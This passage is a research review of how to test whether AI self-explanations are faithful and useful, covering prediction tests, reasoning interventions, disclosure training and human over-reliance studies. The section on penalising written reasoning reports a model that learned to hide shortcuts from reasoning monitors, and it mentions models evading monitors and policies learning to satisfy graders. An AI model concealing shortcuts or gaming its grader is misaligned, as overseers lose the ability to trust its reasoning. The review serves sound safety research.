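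The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas like the one that tripped up GPT-5.2. About 6% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These explanations weren't concentrated in cases where one might suspect a model of hiding a bias. In predicting people's incomes, for example, they were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race.

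Some of the shortfall arises because a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions can't be predicted perfectly, however good the explanations are. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even an observer who knew the most likely answer of Qwen3-32B, an open model, to every question would reach a gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%.

To find out whether models know something about themselves that others don't, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer:

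| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The difference is consistent, but a model that was given only the question and the answer can provide about nine-tenths of the gain. The rest doesn't require a model to observe its own workings. If a network treats chest pain as a strong sign of heart disease, this will affect both its diagnosis and its later explanation, even when the explanation comes from a separate run. A self-explanation can therefore help people predict the model even if it is only another run.

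The choice of test cases limits the conclusion further. Mayne and colleagues took their cases from real data because invented ones are often implausible, such as a combination of symptoms that no patient would have. But factors that usually occur together are also hard to separate in real data. A tester who drew cases from the warehouse's records, for example, would never find a lit lamp over a dry ledge.

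### Where the two studies disagree

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. They explained three older models, including GPT-4, and changed each question in seven ways, for example by replacing a word with a more general one or adding a relevant fact. Explanations raised a weaker language-model judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15.

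These gains are much larger than those Mayne and colleagues found, but the scores probably don't measure the same thing. Hong and Roth's judges first decided whether they had enough information to predict the answer, while Mayne and colleagues' predictors had to answer every time. On one set of questions, Hong and Roth's weaker judge got only 40.5% right without explanations, which is worse than chance, probably because declining to answer counted as a mistake. If so, part of the gain comes from explanations that made the judges more willing to answer.

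Hong and Roth also tested 28 people on GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy in predicting the model's answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People did well when an explanation stated a criterion that they could apply to the new question. But after reading a persuasive comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one participant changed a correct prediction about police officers, even though the comparison didn't determine the model's answer.

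The language-model judge agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so an improvement in a model's predictions is weak evidence that a person's would improve too. Mayne and colleagues treat better prediction as a measure of faithfulness, while Hong and Roth treat it as a measure of usefulness and warn that an explanation can improve predictions without describing how the model decided. The warehouse example supports this warning, at least when the test situations don't distinguish between the possible reasons.

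### Changing the reasoning

Prediction tests compare an explanation with the agent's observed behaviour. If an agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, researchers can also change that text and see whether the action changes to match. For example, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a driving policy that describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre such as "keep lane" or "turn right", and then outputs a path.

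They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Reasoning is mechanistically faithful if the path is actually produced through the text. Writing o for what the car observes, z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three stages of text and a for the path, this requires

p(a, z | o) = p(z₁|o) × p(z₂|z₁) × p(z₃|z₂) × p(a|z₃)

Each stage depends only on the one before it, so if a tester overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever its sensor input. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker than this, requiring only that the stages seem consistent to a reader.

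The formula is so strict that a good driving policy would fail it even if the text had completely determined its choice of manoeuvre. The words "keep lane" don't specify how sharply the road bends, so the policy has to use its view of the road again to draw the path. A more reasonable test would overwrite the manoeuvre and check only whether the car carries out the new one.

Foutter and colleagues consider this kind of intervention too impractical to train on directly, so they train for behavioural faithfulness. They check five links: whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, labelled thousands of examples, and a smaller model called Pinocchio learned to imitate its verdicts. Pinocchio's verdicts then became part of the policy's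 reward. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the results were:

| Training | Average distance from the expert's path | All five links fit | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Also rewarded for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Accurate paths, with swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's verdicts | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

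The third row comes closest to testing what happens when the reasoning is altered. During training, the researchers replaced the policy's reasoning with text from other examples and used the effect as a reward. This reward hardly changed how well the reasoning fitted the path. Pinocchio's verdicts had a much larger effect, but the paths became slightly less accurate. Gemini also graded the final results, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini. Gemini's verdicts matched those of most human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

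Passing all five checks is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but not sufficient, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. If the lamp robot wrote "The ledge is wet. I could fall. I will take the corridor" and then took the corridor, each step would be consistent with the next. The explanation would still be false if the robot had chosen its route because of the lamp.

The researchers then edited 66 scenes to include a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. Their policy's path responded properly in 21 scenes and its reasoning in 12, so in at least nine scenes the path responded although the reasoning didn't. This suggests that what the car sees can affect the path without going through the written reasoning. Reasoning and path responded together, for the same reason, in only five scenes, compared with three for the best competing policy. Foutter and colleagues describe the difference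 as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with such small numbers it could easily be due to chance.

Researchers have changed the reasoning of ordinary language models more directly. In "contextual" tests, they cut the reasoning short or replace it with filler and check whether the answer changes. In "parametric" tests, they change the network's weights instead of the text. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do better on one kind of test and measured the effect on the other. Training on contextual tests improved parametric scores in 40 of 48 cases, and training on parametric tests improved contextual scores in 47 of 55. The two kinds of test therefore seem to measure something in common, although the improvements varied a lot in size.

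If changing the written reasoning changes the answer, the model is using the text. But the text can still omit something that influenced both the reasoning and the answer. For policies that write nothing, such as the lamp robot, researchers have to test an explanation by changing the situation or clamping a feature inside the network.

### Rewarding explanations that name what mattered

Changing the situation also provides a training signal. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert one factor into a question and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, when asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. If the question says Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model may answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. When the added word changes the answer,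 a faithful explanation should mention it.

The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions a factor that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. To score a set of explanations, the researchers calculate the correlation between whether a factor changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a word changes the answer in 50 of 100 questions. If the model mentions it in 40 of those and in 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6. There is no correlation if the model always or never mentions the word.

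Cheah and colleagues trained two open models with about eight billion parameters each. With inserted words, the correlation between mention and influence rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3. If both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.54 means that mention and influence match in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For hints such as "my teacher believes the answer is A", the paper gives the same pair of scores, 0.66 and 0.61, for two training methods. This may be a copying error, so the results for inserted words are a safer guide.

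The other method taught the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this but still didn't mention the influence in their explanations. At least in these models, detecting an influence and disclosing it are apparently separate skills.

The gains carried over to new datasets, with correlations of up to 0.69, but hardly at all to new kinds of factor. When Llama had trained only on inserted words, its correlation for hints was 0.18, equivalent to about 59% matches. Qwen showed no comparable effect, and training on hints didn't help either model with inserted words. Cheah and colleagues take Llama's result as a sign that it partly learned a general rule about disclosing what matters, but one weak result out of four is little evidence for that. Anyone using this method for the warehouse robot would have to assume that an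 explainer trained on lamps might not mention a painted line.

The scores may also overstate the improvement. The researchers measured which factors influenced the model before training and didn't update the measurements as the model changed. Cheah and colleagues note that the model's score could therefore improve if its decisions drifted towards the old measurements, even if its explanations disclosed no more than before. A simple word search checks for mentions of the factors, so it misses paraphrases and can't show whether an explanation describes a factor's role correctly.

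Changing one factor at a time can also miss factors that the policy uses. For example, a robot might take the corridor if the lamp is lit or if it detects water on the ledge. When the lamp is lit and the ledge is wet, switching off the lamp doesn't change the robot's choice, and neither does drying the ledge. The test would therefore count both factors as irrelevant. A tester has to change both together to see the effect.

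### Penalising what a model writes

Rewards of this kind work only because the tester measures influence separately from the text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally did the opposite, and a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

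The two training signals differ most when a factor really did matter:

| Case | Cheah and colleagues' reward | Penalty for writing about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| It mattered, and the text mentions it | 1 | Penalty |
| It mattered, but the text leaves it out | 0 | None |
| It didn't matter, but the text mentions it | 0 | Penalty |
| It didn't matter, and the text leaves it out | 1 | None |

Under the penalty, the model always does better by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, whether or not it takes the shortcut. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought training had removed most of the problem. Google also needed evidence of shortcuts from the model's actions to notice the change.

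Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It also avoids using its reasoning monitors' verdicts as a training signal, according to its safety report on the same model, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure may still make reasoning harder to monitor. He also notes that the model can often evade such monitors when it has a motive to, but that it does worse on hard tasks when it evades them. Written reasoning may therefore be better evidence when a task is too hard for the model to do without it.

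Foutter and colleagues' reward falls between these two. It doesn't penalize disclosures, but it doesn't check what influenced the path. A policy can earn it by acting on its reasoning, or by writing reasoning that fits an action it would have taken anyway. All these training methods also change the network, so for someone who wants an existing policy explained, a better explanation after training may be of a different policy.

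### Putting a hand-written justification through the same tests

Most of these tests don't depend on who wrote the explanation. The strategies that researchers wrote for the two social planners could go through them as well:

| Test | Can a hand-written justification pass? | For the social planners |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers | Yes, in small problems | Needs simulated players, because nobody has an exact model of real ones |
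| Prediction | Yes | Compare the rule with the network's next recommendation or offer |
| Changing the situation | Yes | The network reacted to false pool sizes as the account predicts |
| Changing the reasoning | No | The networks never read the researchers' text |
| Matching mentions to influence | Yes | Vary each factor, including those the account leaves out |

The prediction test would be easy to run in the link game. The rule should predict almost perfectly for links between two cooperators or two defectors. For a link between a cooperator and a defector in the last round, the rule's best prediction is always "break", which would be right about 72% of the time. If a researcher found another factor that raised this figure to 90%, the original account would have missed something important.

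Checking whether the factors an explanation mentions are the ones that influence the network would test the doubtful parts of both accounts. In the link game, the hand-written strategy mentions the round number. A tester could show the network the same links and choices in round 2 and round 14. If its recommendations stayed the same, the account would be mentioning a factor that doesn't affect them. In the pool game, the account leaves out the network's memory. A tester could keep the pool and the latest contributions the same, vary what happened earlier, and see whether the offers change.

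A hand-written justification can't pass the test of changed reasoning because it plays no part in the decision. The same is true of a decision tree, a template or any other account written afterwards, so failing the test doesn't count against it.

Human analysts can also rely on memory, for example by expecting ostracism in the link game. A researcher could check for this by giving a second analyst the same records, with "cooperated" and "defected" replaced by the neutral labels "A" and "B", and seeing whether that analyst finds the same pattern.

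## Testing whether an explanation helps people, and how human-written ones compare

"The lamp was lit" is a faithful explanation of the lamp robot's choice, but it only helps a warehouse manager if she then checks the bulb. Testing the network can't show whether she will, so researchers have to test explanations on people. In most studies, they ask people which explanation they like. In some, they ask experts whether it is correct, and in fewer, they measure what readers can do afterwards, such as predict the agent's actions or reject its bad advice.

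### Which text people prefer

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) showed 128 people five short videos of moves in Frogger. Each video came with three reasons for the move: one written by the translation network, one chosen at random from the players' remarks, and one that three researchers agreed was the players' best remark for that move. People rated how much each reason made them confident in the character, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. They rated the generated reasons higher than the random ones on all four scales, and the best human ones higher than the generated ones.

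The human reasons were the best of those collected, so the result doesn't show that the network writes worse than an average player. It also can't show whether explanations are faithful, because human players made the moves in the videos and there was no policy to explain. Participants judged the reasons partly by comparing them with their own. One asked, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?", which tests plausibility.

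In a second study, 65 people compared the network's longer, whole-board reasons with its shorter ones for the same moves. 48 people said the longer reasons made them more confident in the agent, and 15 chose the shorter ones. Some concluded that one agent planned ahead while the other acted on impulse, although their behaviour was identical.

Zhang and colleagues asked 32 people to compare explanations of ten decisions by their search-and-rescue agents. Participants found the language model's text more helpful than the template's significantly more often than chance would predict, and they did not prefer a human's text to the language model's. In a follow-up, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants could also check an explanation against what the agent did next. Again, they did not prefer explanations by an expert who knew exactly how the agent behaved to the language model's.

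The 320 choices in the first study were probably enough to detect a strong preference for human text, but may not have been enough to detect a weak one. The human and generated texts also tended to mention the same features, which is partly to be expected because the language model's prompt contained sample explanations by an expert.

Gyevnar, Wang and Lucas (2023) report a similar result for self-driving cars in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their program simulates altered versions of a traffic scene to find which factors led to the car's decision, then describes them in words. People rated its explanations as highly as good ones collected from other participants, and the explanations increased their trust in the cars.

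### Checking text against experts

A program's explanations can also be compared with what experts write about the same agent. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that Hayes and Shah did this for their generated policy descriptions in discrete, continuous and multi-agent tasks. This comparison measures correctness, using the expert's text as the standard. It works well for a hand-coded controller, whose code the expert can read, but for a trained network the expert may be inferring reasons from behaviour, just as the program does.

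In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) measured how closely a language model's summaries of agents' behaviour agreed with experts' summaries. The experts were six graduate students who train agents. Three students summarised each agent's behaviour after watching about two minutes of video. The researchers split the students' and the model's summaries into points, counting a full match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. On average, the generated summaries covered 81.4% of the experts' points, and the experts confirmed 81.9% of the generated ones.

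Coverage ranged from 50% for one expert to 100% for others. The experts evidently noticed different things, so the average is hard to interpret without knowing how well one expert's summary would cover another's. A point that no expert confirms may still be true, because the language model had records of 50 complete runs. But some points go beyond what any record of behaviour can show. All three experts rejected one summary's claim that an agent frequently checked for walls, which a log of moves couldn't establish because it shows only when the agent turns.

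The most detailed comparison is in chess. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) generate comments on moves using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source network similar to AlphaZero. For each concept on a list, such as "king safety", they take the positions that an older chess program scores highest and lowest, and train a simple classifier to separate them by the network's internal activity. This gives a direction for each concept, which they use to measure how much a move changes the concept's score. GPT-4o then writes the comment from the concepts that changed the most and the chess program's evaluation.

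Five strong amateur players rated comments on 50 moves, without knowing where each one came from:

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on an online chess forum | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with the evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with the evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

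The full method's comments were rated about as correct as the forum players' and higher on everything else, including clarity and fluency. They probably scored higher on completeness partly because the human comments were only about half as long and their writers weren't trying to cover everything. Correctness, on which the two were about equal, was the most reliable measure, since the judges agreed with one another much more about it (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about the other qualities (0.18 to 0.24).

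Adding concepts mainly reduced simple mistakes. The share of comments that mentioned illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 28% to 20%, and the share that misjudged an immediate advantage fell from 40% to 26%, but wrong evaluations of the move or position rose from 30% to 34%. The moves came from people's games on the forum, so the comments are justifications. They explain whether a human's move was good, not why the network would choose a move.

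In all these studies, players, students or experts wrote the human texts about single decisions or short recordings. Apparently, no one has compared an automatic explanation with an account like the one for the link game, which researchers had already tested with new players.

### What readers can do afterwards

Four kinds of task come closer to measuring usefulness, though people can sometimes succeed at each without understanding the policy:

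| Task | For the warehouse manager | How she could succeed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Say which route the robot will take tomorrow | Tomorrow is just like today |
| Find a flaw | Say what would make the robot fail | She guesses a common fault |
| Choose between agents | Pick the lamp robot or the water robot for a site with unreliable bulbs | One of them obviously drives better |
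| Decide when to follow | Accept or overrule today's route | The robot is nearly always right |

Prediction is the most common of these tests. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people tried to predict what a Pac-Man agent would do next. Saliency maps of the objects on the screen helped them no more than plain screenshots did. This result fits the doubts about saliency maps in Breakout.

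*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested how well four groups of people understood an agent. The groups saw saliency maps, reward decomposition (bars showing how much each kind of reward contributed to an action's value), both, or neither. Those who saw both scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), by roughly three quarters of a standard deviation if the groups were equal in size.

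The bars seem to account for most of that. People with bars scored significantly higher than people without them. The difference for saliency maps was only about 0.3 standard deviations and could be due to chance (p = 0.086). This is encouraging for reward decomposition because the bars show the numbers the agent actually compares, so the explanation that helped people was also fairly faithful.

Explanations that trace causes can improve predictions too. The study of distal explanations tested 90 people in three scenarios (fighting an opponent, search and rescue, and building something with a human), and distal explanations led to better results than two earlier kinds. The gain may come partly from what people learned about the task. Someone who learns that barracks let players train troops can predict most sensible players' moves a little better, whatever their policy.

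Experiments can limit the effect of participants' prior knowledge by hiding what the objects are. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people how a robot taxi chooses its route. The taxi loses points for driving through mud and gains them at recharging stations, but participants saw only yellow squares and green hexagons. They couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud, so they had to learn the trade-offs from the robot's behaviour.

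Narayan borrowed a technique from mathematics teaching, in which pupils find and correct the errors in a wrong solution. Participants saw the robot take a wrong route and had to correct it to match the policy. Combining this with explaining their own predictions aloud helped them remember the policy for longer. Participants who worked backwards from the robot's routes to its rewards made the best predictions. People can learn to predict a policy without a written reason for it, as with AlphaZero's examples for grandmasters.

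Fewer studies test whether explanations help people find flaws in an agent. Mishra and colleagues' study included a warehouse robot that can carry two boxes but has learned to pick up only one at a time. Ten students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used PolicyExplainer to explore the robot's behaviour, and all said the explanations helped them understand it. The researchers didn't score whether the students had found the one-box rule, though they could easily have done so because they knew the flaw. The general method is to put a known fault into an agent and count how many people find it with each kind of explanation.

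The same students compared PolicyExplainer's diagrams with text from Hayes and Shah's method. All ten preferred the diagrams, and some gave up on the text because it was too long to follow. A shorter version might have done better.

To help people choose between agents, researchers often show them selected clips of each one. HIGHLIGHTS, a standard program for this, uses the agent's Q values to pick moments when the choice of action matters most. Admoni and colleagues compared HIGHLIGHTS videos with their own written summaries in a study of 192 people. Of these, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent, and the average rating was 5.97 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is the strongest preference for text.

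The participants then had to match a summary to one of three agents. Those who read the text were not significantly more accurate for any of the agents, but they were significantly more confident in their answers for the agent that could see only nearby squares.

One participant's comment helps explain why people can like the text without performing better with it. In the video, the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random, and the participant was pleased that the summary explained why. But the language model had only a record of what the agent saw and did, so its explanation was a guess. People may value a summary partly because it removes uncertainty that an honest account would leave.

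### When a good reason supports bad advice

Over-reliance means following advice one should have rejected. Chen and colleagues asked 100 people online how well they understood a robot's planned route and how much they trusted the explanation to be correct. Adding "because it leads to the shortest route" increased their trust considerably. People also trusted a list of every step more than a list of only the steps where the choice mattered, though the extra steps didn't support the choice. The participants never had to detect a wrong explanation, so we can't tell from this study whether the extra trust was justified.

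A fluent reason can raise trust in wrong advice as much as in right advice because the reader often has nothing to check it against. "The ledge is wet, so the corridor is safer" sounds as sensible on a dry day when someone has left the lamp on as it does on a wet day. The manager judges the sentence by whether it fits what she knows about ledges, and a language model can write one that fits for almost any recommendation, right or wrong.

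Suppose she has to accept or overrule 100 recommendations, with only two routes to choose from, so that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right route. Without a reason, she accepts 60% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. A fluent but uninformative reason raises this to 90%. An informative reason leads her to accept 90% of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong advice. The number of correct decisions then depends on which recommendations the researchers include:

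| Advice in the study | No reason | Fluent reason | Informative reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 80 right, 20 wrong | 56 | 74 | 84 |
| 50 right, 50 wrong | 50 | 50 | 75 |

The study can distinguish the two kinds of reason only if some of the advice is wrong. An overall improvement can also hide more over-reliance. In the second row, the fluent reason improves her decisions by 18, but she also accepts 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations, up from 12.

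To detect over-reliance, a study must include advice that the researchers know is wrong, present the same advice with and without the explanation, and separately count how often people accept right advice and wrong advice. It also helps to ask participants for a decision before they see the advice, because this distinguishes people who were misled by the advice from people who would have made the same mistake anyway.

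Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To trust or to think*, tested designs that make people think about the problem for themselves, for example by having them decide before they see the advice. These designs can reduce over-reliance, but people dislike them. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, note that the most helpful design got the worst ratings. They also cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and others in which people's trust and preferences did not predict their performance. Choosing the most popular explanation could therefore mean choosing the one that protects people least from over-reliance.

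### Advice on treating sepsis

Doctors face this problem when an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers have used reinforcement learning on hospital records to train policies that recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The right dose is often unclear. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation study, doctors with the same information about a patient prescribed widely different amounts.

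Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both drugs for patients described on a computer. In some cases the doctors had no help, and in others they saw what their peers had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation of which patient data had mattered. The AI suggestions clearly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase their influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to how much the explanations influenced them.

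This suggests that simple explanations of this kind don't make doctors follow AI advice more. It doesn't show whether they help doctors tell good advice from bad, because testing that requires both kinds of advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used both in a hospital simulation suite in 2024. Nineteen doctors examined six simulated patients and told a nurse what to give for the next hour. They then saw a safe or unsafe recommendation with an explanation, and could change their minds.

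The doctors looked at unsafe recommendations for longer than safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they paid no more attention to the accompanying explanations when the advice was unsafe. People can't use an explanation to spot bad advice if they don't look at it when they have doubts. The study included only 19 doctors, which may have been too few to detect a small effect.

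In the 2025 simulation, doctors changed their prescriptions after seeing the advice in 105 of 228 trials (46%). That figure covers both safe and unsafe advice, so it measures influence, not over-reliance. The researchers found no significant link between how far a doctor's first dose was from the average and how likely the doctor was to let unsafe advice through, so an unusual first dose is not a reliable sign of who needs protecting.

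In 2026, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* studied how different kinds of information affect the reasoning of clinicians treating sepsis. Many clinicians questioned their first choice when shown what other doctors had done, particularly when most of those doctors agreed. Flagging unusual features of the patient then helped them revise their assessment. Clinicians found the system irritating when it interfered in decisions they considered routine. The researchers recommend testing these cues in an experiment that measures decision quality.

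*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) did measure quality, but its experiment compared types of advice, not different explanations of the same advice. The researchers first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave six complex decisions to 228 US critical-care physicians, who received one of three types of advice.

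Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the advice, they would have done so in only 31.8%. So they chose the best treatment against the recommendation in at least 24.5% of decisions, which is more than a third of the cases where the advice was wrong.

Participants who got less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, chose the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions. This is surprising, since people seem more likely to follow a plain recommendation blindly. But Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians selectively adapted the recommendations and improved on weak ones. A definite dose may give experts a specific proposal to challenge, while someone with less knowledge than a critical-care physician might just accept it.

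### Training explanations on people's decisions

Shu and colleagues train a language model to write explanations that lead people to the right answer. Earlier systems chose explanations that would make people agree with the AI or take some other intended action. Rewarding correct decisions, unlike rewarding agreement, does not reward over-reliance when the AI is wrong.

The task was to judge whether a short social-media post was written by a person or by AI. Explanations took the form of hints such as "Look for em dashes", with no verdict. Shu and colleagues chose this format so that readers would return to the text and make up their own minds. The training had four steps:

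1. Three leading language models wrote hints for 2,712 posts, half of them written by AI.
2. On a public website, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with the help of these hints. They were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing.
3. A small network, the decision simulator, learned to predict from a post and a hint how likely people were to answer "AI".
4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded an open model, Qwen 3.6, for hints after which the simulator expected people to be right.

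If q is the simulator's predicted probability of a correct answer, the reward is

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

minus small penalties for long hints and for drifting too far from the original model. A hint that makes people right 90% of the time earns about 0.89, one that leaves them guessing earns 0.31, and one that misleads them 90% of the time earns −1.30. The logarithm makes a badly misleading hint much more costly than a good one is valuable.

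In the main experiment, 693 new people made 7,455 decisions. Each saw hints from one of four versions of the model. The figures below are estimates that adjust for differences between posts and between people:

| What the training rewarded | Accuracy overall | On human posts | On AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human decisions | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Predicted decisions of a language model imitating people | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
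| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that a language model preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

Training on human decisions beat the next best method by more than eight percentage points. The second row shows why the researchers needed real people. The language model used in their place answered correctly 76.4% of the time with the original hints, far more often than the volunteers did. It could apparently recognise AI text without the hints, so its decisions were a poor guide to which hints help people who can't.

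None of the four groups worked without hints, so the experiment shows which hints are better but not how much they improve on having none. The version of the model trained on its own verdicts was correct on 85.7% of test posts, but people who read its hints were right only 54.6% of the time. They would have done much better by accepting its verdict. The method therefore matters most where a person has to make the decision, or where the model's verdict isn't good enough to follow.

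### Good decisions and true reasons

A hint earns this reward by leading people to the right answer, even if it points to a phrase that played no part in the model's judgement that the post is AI-written.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI-written post describes its author as "pumped but pretty nervous". A hint could accurately describe the phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests AI, or as informal and emotional, which suggests a person. In the first set of decisions, people correctly identified 65.3% of AI posts when the hint contained words that suggest AI, such as "polished" or "structured", and 37.3% when it contained words that suggest a person, such as "typo" or "awkward".

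The posts in the two groups may also have differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But a model could earn a high reward by choosing adjectives that hint at its verdict. Readers who followed the hint would be relying on the AI almost as much as if it had stated the verdict. The reward in *Policy-to-Language* has the same weakness.

Training on decisions can also favour the true reason, as the warehouse shows. Suppose the lamp robot has taken the corridor and the manager must decide whether to let it continue. These are invented probabilities that she decides correctly, with the rewards from Shu and colleagues' formula:

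| Situation | After "the ledge was wet" | After "the lamp was lit" |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is lit and the ledge is wet | 0.95 (reward 0.95) | 0.90 (reward 0.89) |
| The lamp is lit but the ledge is dry | 0.05 (reward −2.00) | 0.80 (reward 0.78) |

On ordinary wet days, the false explanation does slightly better because it convinces her immediately, while the true one leads her to check the ledge. Training on only such days will favour the false explanation. But when someone has left the lamp on over a dry ledge, the false explanation does far worse. The true explanation earns a higher average reward once these cases make up about 2% of the training, or about 6% if the reward is simply the probability of a correct decision.

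Rewarding an explainer when readers make good decisions can keep its explanations faithful if the training includes enough cases where the policy goes wrong and the reader has some way to check. The usual records of a reliable agent would contain few of these cases, so an explainer trained on those records would learn to reassure people.

A third explanation, "The ledge is actually dry, so the shorter route is fine," does better than both. On the day with the dry ledge, it would lead the manager to the right decision almost every time, but it doesn't explain the robot's choice. An explainer that can observe the ledge directly could say this without mentioning the lamp, and the manager still wouldn't know about the fault.

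That may be enough for a manager who only wants today's delivery to arrive, but an engineer deciding whether to keep using the robot needs to know about the lamp. To train an explainer for the engineer, researchers could reward it when she makes the right decisions about new situations, such as whether the robot is safe to use while the bulb is broken. They could also give the reward only when the explainer's reason passes a separate faithfulness test.
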